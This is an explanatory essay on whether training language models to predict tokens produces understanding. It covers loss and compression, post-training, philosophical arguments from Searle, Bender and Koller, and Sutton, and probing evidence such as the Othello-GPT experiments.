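# Does training on tokens give a language model an understanding of what it is taught?

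## What does training on tokens do, and what would count as understanding?

A language model is a computer system that gives a probability to every word that might come next in a text. The idea dates from the late 1940s, when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess a passage letter by letter and told them the answer whenever they guessed wrong. He wanted to measure how much information ordinary language carries. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, describes the training of today's large language models as a version of the same game. Training now uses trillions of words, and each guess slightly changes the numbers inside the model to make the word that actually came next more probable.

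Models trained on tokens translate, write software and answer questions on most subjects, but people disagree about whether they understand any of it. Critics object that training only makes some strings of text more probable than others and never supplies what the strings are about. Some critics mean that the model does not understand what it learns, while others mean that the people who train the model do not know what each piece of data teaches it.

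### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Before training, developers build a vocabulary of tokens, usually by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair. After tens of thousands of merges, common words are single tokens, and rare words can still be built from pieces ("low" and "er" for "lower"). English dominates the text used to build most vocabularies, so text in other languages breaks into more tokens. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title by Einstein.

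The model uses each token's index number to look up a list of numbers called an embedding, which may be 768 or 1,024 numbers long. The embeddings then pass through many layers of arithmetic. The weights are the numbers in that arithmetic that stay fixed after training, and a large model has billions of them. The activations are the numbers the layers compute from the input text, and they differ with every sentence.

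Language models are usually transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. For example, the word "bank" starts with an embedding that fits both money and rivers, but if "water", "mud" and "fish" appear shortly before it, attention can bring in the information needed to identify it as a riverbank. The other layers combine the copied information and add associations stored in the weights. Researchers call a pattern in the activations a representation if it carries information about something and later computation can use that information. They look for representations with probes, which are small models trained to read a property from the activations, and with interventions, which change the activations to see whether the output changes as predicted.

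At the end of its computation, the model produces one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. To write text, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the computation again.

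### One step of training

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", and the model has processed the words up to and including "is". For simplicity, assume there are only three candidates for the next token. The model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25, "Lyon" 0.60 and "the" 0.15.

Training reduces a number called the loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A probability of 0.25 is one half times one half, so the loss is 2 bits. If the model had given Paris a probability of 1, the loss would have been zero, and at a probability of one in a thousand it would have been about 10 bits.

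Training then uses the gradient to determine which way to change each number in the model. The gradient measures how fast the loss would rise if that number rose a little. For each token's raw score, it is the predicted probability minus the true value, which is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others. Jurafsky and Martin derive this in their chapter *Logistic Regression*.

| Candidate | Probability | True value | Gradient on the raw score | Probability after one step |
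|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.25 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.54 |
| Lyon | 0.60 | 0 | +0.60 | 0.33 |
| the | 0.15 | 0 | +0.15 | 0.13 |

These gradients are calculated using the natural logarithm. In bits, all three would be about 1.44 times larger, with the same direction. A negative gradient means that raising the score would lower the loss, so the score for Paris should go up and the other two should go down, Lyon's by much more than that of "the" because the model had given Lyon more probability. The last column shows what would happen if the scores themselves moved by exactly these amounts in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss would fall from 2 bits to about 0.9.

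The scores are outputs, so training can change them only by changing the weights. An algorithm called backpropagation carries the gradient backwards through the layers and calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. Each weight, including those in the embeddings, then moves a small distance against its gradient, usually after averaging over a batch of examples. The chapter *Large Language Models* in the same textbook explains that training then continues to the next position with the actual text, whatever the model predicted. The next guess therefore starts from "The capital of France is Paris" even though the model favoured Lyon.

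Nothing in this calculation refers to France. Paris counts as the right token only because it comes next in the text. Developers can therefore train on so much of the web because nobody has to label it, but a false sentence also trains the model in the same way as a true one. If a model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.25 after "The capital of Australia is", and the text continued with "Sydney", the loss would again be 2 bits and the gradient on that token's score would again be −0.75. If a web page called Lyon the capital of France, the loss in the example would be only 0.74 bits, and the step would make the false sentence even more probable.

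The arithmetic of training doesn't settle what the weights come to hold. They might hold something that deserves to be called the fact that Paris is the capital of France, or just a tendency to continue one particular phrase with one particular word. We can only find out which from evidence about trained models, and the answer may differ from fact to fact.

There is some reason to expect training on tokens to produce more than habits. Jurafsky and Martin give a few sentences with the last word missing. Anyone who can reliably complete "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" with "flowers" has grouped those plants as a kind. Completing "The square root of 4 is" requires arithmetic. The next word after "The professor said that" may be "he" if the text usually makes professors male, and then the model learns the bias along with the grammar. More generally, Beckmann and Queloz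 (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that training will teach a model to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if doing so helps it predict later tokens, but not otherwise.

A sceptic can reply that counting can also achieve a lot. Before neural networks became standard, language models were tables of counts called n-gram models, which predict a word from how often it has followed the previous one, two or more words. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes work by Tyler Chang and co-authors that compared small neural models (about 124 million weights) with such tables at many points during training. Early on, the neural models' predictions resembled those based on single-word frequency, most closely at around step 1,000. Their resemblance to predictions based on counts of pairs peaked next, followed by triples, fours and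 fives. After that, the predictions became less like those of any such table. The sceptic's account therefore fits early training fairly well. But comparing predictions does not show how either system makes them, so these results do not yet show what replaced counting later in training.

### Loss as code length

There is a second way to read the loss, and it gives an exact sense to the idea that training works on bits. Two people who have the same language model can use it to send each other text in shortened form. The sender takes the line from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the model's probabilities. In the example, Paris gets the first quarter, Lyon the next 0.60 and "the" the rest. To send "Paris", the sender only has to indicate the first quarter, and the binary digits 00 do exactly that. The next token divides that quarter again in proportion to the new probabilities, and so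 on to the end of the text. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions and recovers every token. This is arithmetic coding, and the length of the message is, to within a bit or two for the entire text,

−log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − log₂ p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − …

where each term is the loss on one token given the tokens before it. Paris costs 2 bits, and Lyon would have cost 0.74. (Fractions make sense because the costs add up over a long message.) *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) draws the consequence that how far a text shrinks depends almost entirely on how good the model's predictions are. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, state it from the side of training: to minimise the loss is to minimise the number of bits that the training text would take up.

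A bit in this sense measures how improbable a token was under the model, not how much content it carries. A surprising typing error can account for more bits than an important truth that the model already predicts.

Delétang and colleagues also tested how far the equivalence extends by using Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model trained mainly on text, to compress other kinds of data. It shrank patches of photographs to 43.4% of their size and recordings of speech to 16.4%, while PNG and FLAC, the formats designed for those jobs, reached 58.5% and 30.3%. These figures leave out the size of the model, which the receiver also needs. The smaller Llama 2 7B compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but with the model's weights included, the total was about fourteen times the size of the original.

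In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat training as the search for a two-part code, in which one part is the model and the other is the text as the model compresses it. A model of limited size saves the most bits by storing the most frequent patterns first. Grammar recurs in every sentence, so it should come first, followed by widely repeated facts and then rarer ones. Whatever does not fit stays in the second part, along with what no model could predict, such as a writer's choice among several phrasings. Their experiments used data about individuals, some of whom appeared far more often than others, and found the predicted order. Small models failed to learn facts below a certain frequency and gave wrong answers instead, while larger models also learned some of the rarer facts.

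This is a reason to expect a model trained to predict text to learn regularities of the world the text describes, but it doesn't show that the model understands them. The file compressor gzip shrinks the same Wikipedia text to about 32% of its original size by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier occurrences, and hardly anyone would say that gzip understands Wikipedia. Whether a compressor understands the text depends on which regularities it uses and how it represents them.

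### What changes after pretraining

Everything so far describes pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage. A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is often not what a user wants. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It replied with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, which is a plausible next line in a list of exercises. Developers address this with post-training, which uses several kinds of training signal.

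Instruction tuning is a kind of fine-tuning, which means further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. Developers collect instructions together with good responses and train the model on them. People now choose the text for what it demonstrates. The loss is the same as before, except that only the tokens of the response count.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better by a person or another model. Training makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so. The model is therefore also trained on what not to write, but an answer can be marked as better and still be false. In one pair in the textbook, adapted from a public dataset, the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, since tomatoes are fruits. The rejected answer is "Yes." The chosen answer starts with an admission of ignorance, then claims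 that in the US all processed foods that come in a bottle are called smoothies. Training on this pair makes the chosen answer more probable even though that claim is false.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores a whole answer. The model writes out a solution to an arithmetic problem, for example, a program checks the result, and training raises the probability of the responses that passed. The model has no reference text to match token by token, so it can arrive at solutions that no one wrote down for it. Correctness now affects the training signal directly, at least for the final answer, but only to the extent that the program checks it. Some of these tasks test only form. One asks whether the moon landing was government propaganda and accepts any answer that contains one of three set phrases, for yes, no or maybe.

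The claim that language models are "just trained to predict the next word" is true of pretraining but incomplete for the finished model. I think a sceptic should say that post-training answers the critics only in part, because a model rewarded for right answers could still reach them in different ways.

### Two charges that come apart

The claim that a model does not understand what it is taught is easy to confuse with the claim that its developers do not know what they are teaching it, but either could be true without the other. A model might understand a great deal that its developers never meant to teach and do not know it has learned. A plain table of word counts understands nothing, even though its developers know exactly what each sentence adds to it.

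The charge against developers starts with how little the usual measurements reveal. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 15 trillion tokens, and nobody can read that much text or trace how each sentence changed the model's 405 billion weights. Developers watch the loss fall, but Trott points out that each point on that curve averages over many contexts. Developers can't tell from that average alone whether a model learned parts of speech, grammatical constructions and similarities of meaning all at once or one after another. Post-training gives them more control over the examples, but the ketchup pair shows that choosing an example does not determine what the model learns from it. That pair could teach a model to admit ignorance, to avoid curt answers, or to say false things about bottled food.

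The charge against the model needs something else before anyone can test it, namely an account of what understanding would be.

### Three grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz base their account of understanding on an idea with wide support among philosophers who write about knowledge. On this view, understanding something means grasping how its parts connect, which is more than knowing separate facts. They distinguish three grades of understanding, according to what a model connects.

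Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. A text may call the Golden Gate Bridge by its name, describe it as San Francisco's most famous landmark, or mention an orange bridge in another language. Researchers working on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found a feature (a direction in the activations that responds to one identifiable concept) that was active for such descriptions across languages and for pictures of the bridge. It was most active only when the bridge was present. Beckmann and Queloz accept that such a correlation alone would not amount to a concept. They also want the feature to help cause what the model writes, which interventions can test.

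A model has state-of-the-world understanding when the connections between its concepts match the facts. For example, a model could produce the sentence "Marie Curie was a physicist" because the words often occur together. It has this grade of understanding if it produces the sentence because its representation of Curie is linked to its representation of physicists. That link should also work when a text describes her without naming her. This grade also includes keeping track of change, so when an object in a story is moved from one room to another, the model has to update its internal record.

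Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that accounts for them. For example, a model might store thousands of sums one by one, or it might have a circuit (a set of connected components that together carry out a computation) that gives the answer to sums that were not in its training data. Beckmann and Queloz point to grokking, in which a model seems for a long time to only memorise its training examples, then abruptly starts to get new examples right. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, as one would expect if a compact rule had replaced a long list.

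On this account, it makes more sense to ask which mechanism a language model uses in a given case than whether language models as a class understand. The same model can use a rule for one task and a shallow heuristic (a shortcut that gives right answers in many cases without capturing why they are right) for the next, or both on a single question. Researchers can test which mechanism the model uses, but treating the result as evidence about understanding assumes that understanding consists in grasping connections and that the right internal organisation is enough for grasping them.

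Some philosophers reject that assumption. They hold that understanding a meaning requires a conscious experience of grasping it, so a model without experience could reach all three grades and still understand nothing. Experiments on language models measure activations and answers, which do not show whether the model has any experience, so evidence for or against the three grades does not test this view.

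## Why do critics say that predicting text cannot produce understanding?

Some critics think they can show, without looking inside a language model, that it understands nothing, but they disagree about what it lacks. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that text leaves out half of what a learner needs to learn meaning. The computer scientist Richard Sutton thinks the model lacks the feedback that an animal gets from acting in the world. Different training might satisfy these critics, but it could not have satisfied the philosopher John Searle, who thought that no computer program could supply what was missing.

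### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to a program from Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story never says whether he did. Some researchers claimed that the program literally understood the story.

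Searle imagines himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rulebook in English. The rules identify the Chinese symbols only by their shapes and tell him which ones to hand out in response to the ones that come in. The people outside call what they send in "questions" and what he hands back "answers", but he doesn't know that. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He argues that a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing he lacks.

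The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that Searle uses "strong AI" to mean, roughly, the view that running the right program is enough for understanding.

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system that runs it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

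For a language model, the rulebook would contain billions of weights, and Searle would spend a very long time multiplying and adding. He could do this arithmetic without learning Chinese, whether training or a programmer set the weights. Searle grants from the start that the answers are perfect, so fluency alone can't undermine the thought experiment, although Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* claims that large language models fatally undermine it.

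The most common response, called the systems reply, is that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and do the calculations in his head. He would then contain the whole system but still wouldn't know which symbol means "hamburger". Searle adds that if turning inputs into suitable outputs were enough for understanding, we would have to say that stomachs understand things, because a stomach can also be described as processing information.

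Several philosophers reject the memorising answer's step from "the man does not understand" to "nothing in the man understands". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole asks what would happen if someone asked the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The replies would not describe Searle, whose memories and opinions play no part in producing them. If anyone understands the questions, it is a second mind that the running program creates, much as one computer can run two game characters with different abilities. Cole also imagines that each of your neurons is conscious. None of them would understand English, and they might find it hard to believe that together they produce someone who does.

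These replies show that Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't prove the room lacks understanding, but they don't show that it has any. Searle's objection to the systems reply applies to them too: the only reason to believe in the second mind is that the answers are good, and the dispute is over whether good answers are enough.

Searle's argument also applies to systems that handle more than text. If the computer were in a robot, receiving symbols from a camera and sending out symbols that controlled motors, Searle says he could do its job without knowing where the incoming symbols came from. He also says he could simulate every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, by operating valves on water pipes, without understanding Chinese. In his view, understanding depends on causal powers that brains have because of their biology, and a simulation copies only the pattern of the firings. He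 leaves it to science to find out what those powers are and whether other materials could have them. If he is right, a system could not understand just by running a program, even one trained on video, with rewards or in a robot body.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make an argument about the training data. They use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I. E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, so M consists of pairs of an expression and something a speaker can use it to get across. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. Their argument then runs:

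1. Communicative intents are about something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open.
2. The training data of a language model contain expressions but no intents.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information to learn which intents they go with.
4. Therefore a system that learns only from expressions cannot learn meaning.

The difficulty is older than language models. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used the name "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how symbols get connected to the things they stand for. His example was someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more symbols.

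Bender and Koller illustrate their case with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it, the octopus can only send back something like "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that after similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail here because it can't connect the words to actual sticks and bears. When they gave the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from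 2019, it generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

Searle's room always answers perfectly, but the octopus eventually fails to answer convincingly, so Bender and Koller made a testable prediction. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, which fits the story poorly but doesn't refute the argument. The octopus had overheard only two people's conversations, while the web contains a great deal of advice on bears. The argument also applies only to systems trained solely to predict strings, not to those also trained on preferences, rewards or images.

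The weakest premise is that expressions don't carry enough information. Bender and Koller accept that what the octopus learned reflects the intents of A and B. People write differently about coconuts and nails partly because the objects are different. A learner that sees only the writing therefore has some evidence about the objects, but it is an open question how much of their meaning it can recover.

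In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill question the definition of meaning instead. They argue that a concept's meaning comes largely from its conceptual role, or how it relates to other concepts. The concept of a coconut, for example, is tied to palm trees, shells and food. People understand many words that have no object to point at, such as "unicorn", "justice" and "seven". Piantadosi and Hill conclude that researchers can't tell from a model's architecture, training data or objective whether it has meanings, and have to examine how its internal states relate to each other.

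One problem for this view is that the same relations between words can fit more than one world. Suppose someone swapped "left" and "right" in every text ever written, including the texts about which side the heart is on and which hand most people write with. The words would relate to each other exactly as before, so a learner with only text could not tell which side was which. Bender and Koller describe a similar gap when they say the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. Conceptual role might be enough for a model to reason well about coconuts but not to recognise one. Training on images with captions could close much of that gap, because once some words are tied to pictures, their relations to other words help to fix what those other words mean.

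Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), argue that a model's words may already be connected to the world. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because he learned it from a community in which some people could tell them apart. A model learns from text written by people in such a community, so its word "elm" also has a history that leads back to elms. If an ant happened to trace "elm" in the sand, its tracks would refer to nothing because they would have no such history.

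One can dispute whether a language model belongs to the community in the right way, since it may not intend to use words as others do. But even if its words do refer, that gives it very little understanding. Putnam's "elm" referred to elms although he knew almost nothing about them. Mandelkern and Linzen's reply counters the claim that a model's words refer to nothing, but leaves open how much the model understands about what they refer to.

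### How much meaning can a learner recover from text?

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) try to answer this question with proofs in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They start from the fact that text contains assertions. For example, programmers write checks into their code, such as a line stating that the square of 3 equals 9. Someone who did not know what the symbols meant could still learn from this line that the two expressions have the same value.

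In the model used by Merrill and his co-authors, the learner can ask whether any two expressions are equal in a given context, and the answers are always correct. It has to represent expressions in a way that shows which ones have the same meaning. Merrill and his co-authors prove that this is possible if the language is strongly transparent, which means that every expression has the same value in every context. The learner can go through all possible expressions in a fixed order and represent each one by the first expression that equals it. "5 + 3", "2 × 4" and "8" then all get the same representation, so the learner can tell that they have the same meaning but not what that meaning is.

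In most languages, the meaning of an expression can depend on its context. The value of "n + 1" in a program depends on what n is at that point, and "I am here" depends on who says it and where. For some classes of languages with such expressions, the paper proves that no single procedure can learn the meanings in every language in the class. The procedure has to give its answer after a finite number of queries, and the class contains languages that differ only in cases those queries did not cover.

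Both results depend on assumptions that don't hold for a language model. The positive result assumes a source that correctly answers any question. Real text is much less helpful, so the result overestimates what can be learned from the web. The negative result rules out only a procedure that is exactly right for every language in the class. A model could still get most English sentences right without contradicting this result, and people do no better than that.

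In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen study a different relation, entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "She adopted a black dog" entails "She adopted a dog", so a writer who avoids redundancy will hardly ever put the second sentence after the first. Adding it there would be as redundant as writing "She adopted a dog" twice. The paper proves that one can therefore recover entailment by comparing the probabilities of such sequences. The proof assumes that writers avoid redundancy and that the model has learned the probabilities of their texts perfectly.

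*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill et al., 2024) tested the idea on real language models. The probabilities predicted entailment better than chance across many datasets, but in the opposite direction from the theory, probably because people repeat themselves more than the theory allows, for example when they explain or sum up what they have just written. So text carries information about meaning, contrary to the strongest form of Bender and Koller's premise, but what a learner can get from it depends on the language and its writers' habits.

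### Predicting people and predicting the world

Sutton received the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards. He explained his objection to language models in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025). He says that a model of the world predicts what will happen, while a language model predicts what a person would say. He also argues that knowledge needs a ground truth to check it against. When a language model talks to a user, it gets no signal about what it should have said, and an unexpected reply does not change its weights. Sutton concludes that language models have no world model and nothing that deserves to be called knowledge.

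Patel objects that predicting what comes next and adjusting after a surprise is exactly what next-token prediction involves. Sutton replies that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response.

His contrast is too sharp for much of what people write. Laboratory reports, match commentaries and questions on programming forums record what happened after someone did something. Having learned that ice melts helps a model predict the next sentence of a report about an ice cube in a hot pan. But the model gets only the outcomes that somebody wrote down, and during pretraining it never tries anything itself to see what happens.

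In a follow-up essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argues that even if Sutton is right that a language model is a model of what people say, it is still useful. It gives the system a prior, a starting set of expectations that later evidence can correct. A system can learn from rewards only if it sometimes earns one. A model that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, so it would practically never receive a reward. A model that has learned from human solutions gets some problems right, so it earns rewards it can learn from. Patel cites models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad this way.

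Sutton had already rejected this in the interview. He said that a prior is a first guess at the truth, and that a language model has no truth to guess about. Patel answers that the rewards provide that truth, since a program either runs or doesn't. This answer works well for mathematics and code. Sutton accepts that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he compares this to planning with known rules, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

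Patel also cites two programs that play the board game Go. AlphaGo started from human games, while AlphaZero learned entirely by playing against itself. Both were better than any human, so starting from human games didn't limit AlphaGo to human skill. But AlphaZero was the better player, as Sutton would expect. Patel also concedes that language models don't keep learning while in use, and that a reward at the end of a task provides only about a bit of information, even if the task took tens of thousands of tokens.

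By 2026 the two were closer than the interview suggests. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an investor's podcast on which Sutton and Javed presented their new company, Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", although in practice researchers who rely on human knowledge tend to neglect learning. He called language models an amazing breakthrough in the skilled use of language, which he put at 20 or 25 percent of intelligence. His main complaint was still that their weights never change in use. That is a serious limitation, but it isn't the same as a lack of understanding, since some people with amnesia can't form new long-term memories and still understand what others say to them.

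Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also thinks that language models lack a proper model of the world. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argues that much common sense isn't written down, because people get it from dealing with the physical world. He wants systems to learn also by prediction, but from video and other sensory data. They would predict an abstract description of what comes next, without every detail, and use those predictions to plan. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds such systems. His criticism would apply less to a model that learned from enough of the right sensory data, which again sets him apart from Searle.

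### From the objective to the result

Many casual dismissals of language models rest on a more general argument that because the training objective involves only tokens, training can produce only statistics about tokens. This conclusion does not follow, because a system's mechanisms need not resemble the goal that shaped them.

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that knowing what a system was shaped to do doesn't tell us how it solves a problem. Evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, yet someone doing arithmetic isn't thinking about reproduction. Many neuroscientists also think the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input, but a person carrying the one in a sum doesn't experience that as predicting. Similarly, training a model to predict tokens might produce mechanisms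 that do arithmetic.

Alexander's example of a model's internal workings is how it predicts line breaks. When lines have a limited length, a model has to work out whether the next word will fit. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions, and compares this number with the line length by what amounts to rotating the curve. This is clearly more than a table of which token tends to follow which. But it is still a count of characters, so it doesn't show that the model represents anything outside the text. Board games provide stronger evidence that models can do this, because models trained only on lists of moves turned out to track the pieces. Alexander says only that the inside of a language model "probably looks like a world-model".

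Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that good prediction requires understanding. In a 2023 conversation, he imagined a detective novel that stops on the last page, just before the detective names the culprit. To predict the name, a model would have to follow the plot, weigh the clues and work out who did it. *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) summarises his broader idea that compressing data well drives a model to discover the hidden laws that produced them.

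Perfect prediction might require solving the crime in this example, but training doesn't require perfect prediction. Suppose a model has narrowed the culprit down to six suspects and gives each the same probability. Encoding the name then takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits. A novel of 100,000 words takes about 400,000 bits at the rate Llama 2 7B compressed Wikipedia, so solving the crime would save less than a thousandth of one percent. Learning common phrases and the way characters talk would save far more. Similar puzzles occur in many books, and the savings add up, but that doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to solve them.

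A model can also get the culprit's name right without solving the mystery. It might have seen a plot summary on the web, or learned that in detective novels the least suspicious guest is often guilty. If these shortcuts predict the name as well as real detective work does, the loss on that page is the same. The methods would give different answers on a new novel that broke the conventions of the genre. Even a model that predicts extremely well can fail to learn the underlying rule. For example, one model predicted the orbits of planets without learning Newton's law of gravitation.

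Pietsch explains in more detail how prediction could lead to causal knowledge. A learner that sees enough varied text can compare passages that differ in one respect and see whether the continuation changes, much as an experimenter changes one condition at a time. Pietsch argues that language models learn in roughly this way, and that the causal structure they find will match the world if the training texts are "adequately chosen". That condition matters a great deal because if journals published only the successful trials of a drug, a model could learn the pattern in the articles perfectly and still be wrong about how well the drug works.

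Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that good answers can't settle whether training produced understanding, because developers optimise language models to produce text that looks like the work of someone who understands. Treating that text as a sign of understanding would mean using the same test to build the system and to judge it. A model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knew the law, and Salvaggio thinks we should claim no more than that. He makes an exception for code, because code either runs or doesn't, and it is hard to tell a model that behaves as if it can program from one that can.

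His objection is strongest for fluent prose and weaker for problems that can't be answered just by sounding right. But even a model that passed the bar exam could have either reasoned about the cases or recognised the questions, and the difference should show in its activations.

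## Do models represent the things their text is about?

A model's activations are lists of numbers without labels, so nobody can tell by looking at them whether they carry information about bears, cities or court cases. Researchers usually test for such information with probes. Since 2022, probes have recovered the positions of discs on a board, the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical figures from models trained only to predict tokens. These results are the best-known evidence that such models represent what their text is about, but a successful probe is weaker evidence than it seems.

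### What a probe shows

To test whether a model represents where places are, a researcher can run thousands of place names through it and save the activations at the last token of each name, perhaps 4,096 numbers per name. They then fit a probe, which here is a weighted sum of those numbers, choosing the weights so that the sum comes as close as possible to each place's latitude. They do the same for longitude. The language model itself doesn't change. A probe has so many weights that it could memorise the places it was fitted on, so only its predictions for other places count as evidence.

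If the property is a category, such as "empty" or "black", the score is the share of wrong answers. For a quantity such as latitude, researchers usually report R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that gives the average latitude for every place scores 0.

A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the model's activations. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, which can find more complicated patterns but may also compute information that the researcher then credits to the model. For example, a list of chess moves determines where every piece stands, because anyone who knows the rules can replay the game. A powerful enough probe could learn to replay it from activations that merely stored the moves.

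One check is to fit the same probe to a copy of the network with random weights. Even an untrained network passes on some information about its input in scrambled form, so the relevant measure is how much better the probe does after training. Another check is the control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. The researcher gives every word an arbitrary label and fits the same kind of probe to predict it. The model can't represent labels made up afterwards, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. A probe is more convincing if it does well on the real property and badly on the arbitrary labels.

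Even when a probe finds information in a model's activations, the model may not use it. Researchers test whether it does with interventions. They change the activations until the probe gives a different answer, then check whether the model's output changes to match.

### A board game without a board

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied all of these steps except the control task to a model that learned the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show the colour of each disc.

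Their model, Othello-GPT, learned from 20 million games made of random legal moves. Each move was one token that named a square, such as A4. There were 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are already filled when the game starts. The data contained no explicit description of the board, the colours, the rules or which squares were next to each other.

On new games, the move that Othello-GPT rated most probable was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that did not open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

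They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes had error rates that never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. Both networks had received the same moves, so if the nonlinear probes had been working out the board from the moves on their own, they should have done about equally well on both.

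For the intervention, Li and colleagues picked a square and changed the model's activations until the probe's output showed a different disc there. They used the gradient, as in training, but adjusted the activations instead of the weights. They had to edit several layers because later layers otherwise partly restored the original board from unedited activations. If the edited board had nine legal moves, for example, they took the model's nine most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves left out. Measured against the legal moves on the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it.

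"Emergent World Representations" repeated the test with boards that no legal game can produce, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have seen any game continue from such a board, so it can't have been recalling one.

The linear probes failed because of how the researchers had labelled the discs. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, fitted linear probes to the same network but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. Accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. The players alternate, so a direction in the activations that means "mine" goes with black discs before one move and white discs before the next. To recover the colour, a probe would have to combine that direction with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. The relative labels also suit the task better,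 because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players when stated in those terms. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports 99.5% accuracy with the same labels.

The simpler description also made the intervention simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" to the activations to turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, and the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. They also found that late in a game the model often arrives at the legal moves before it has worked out the entire board, so it doesn't always depend on it.

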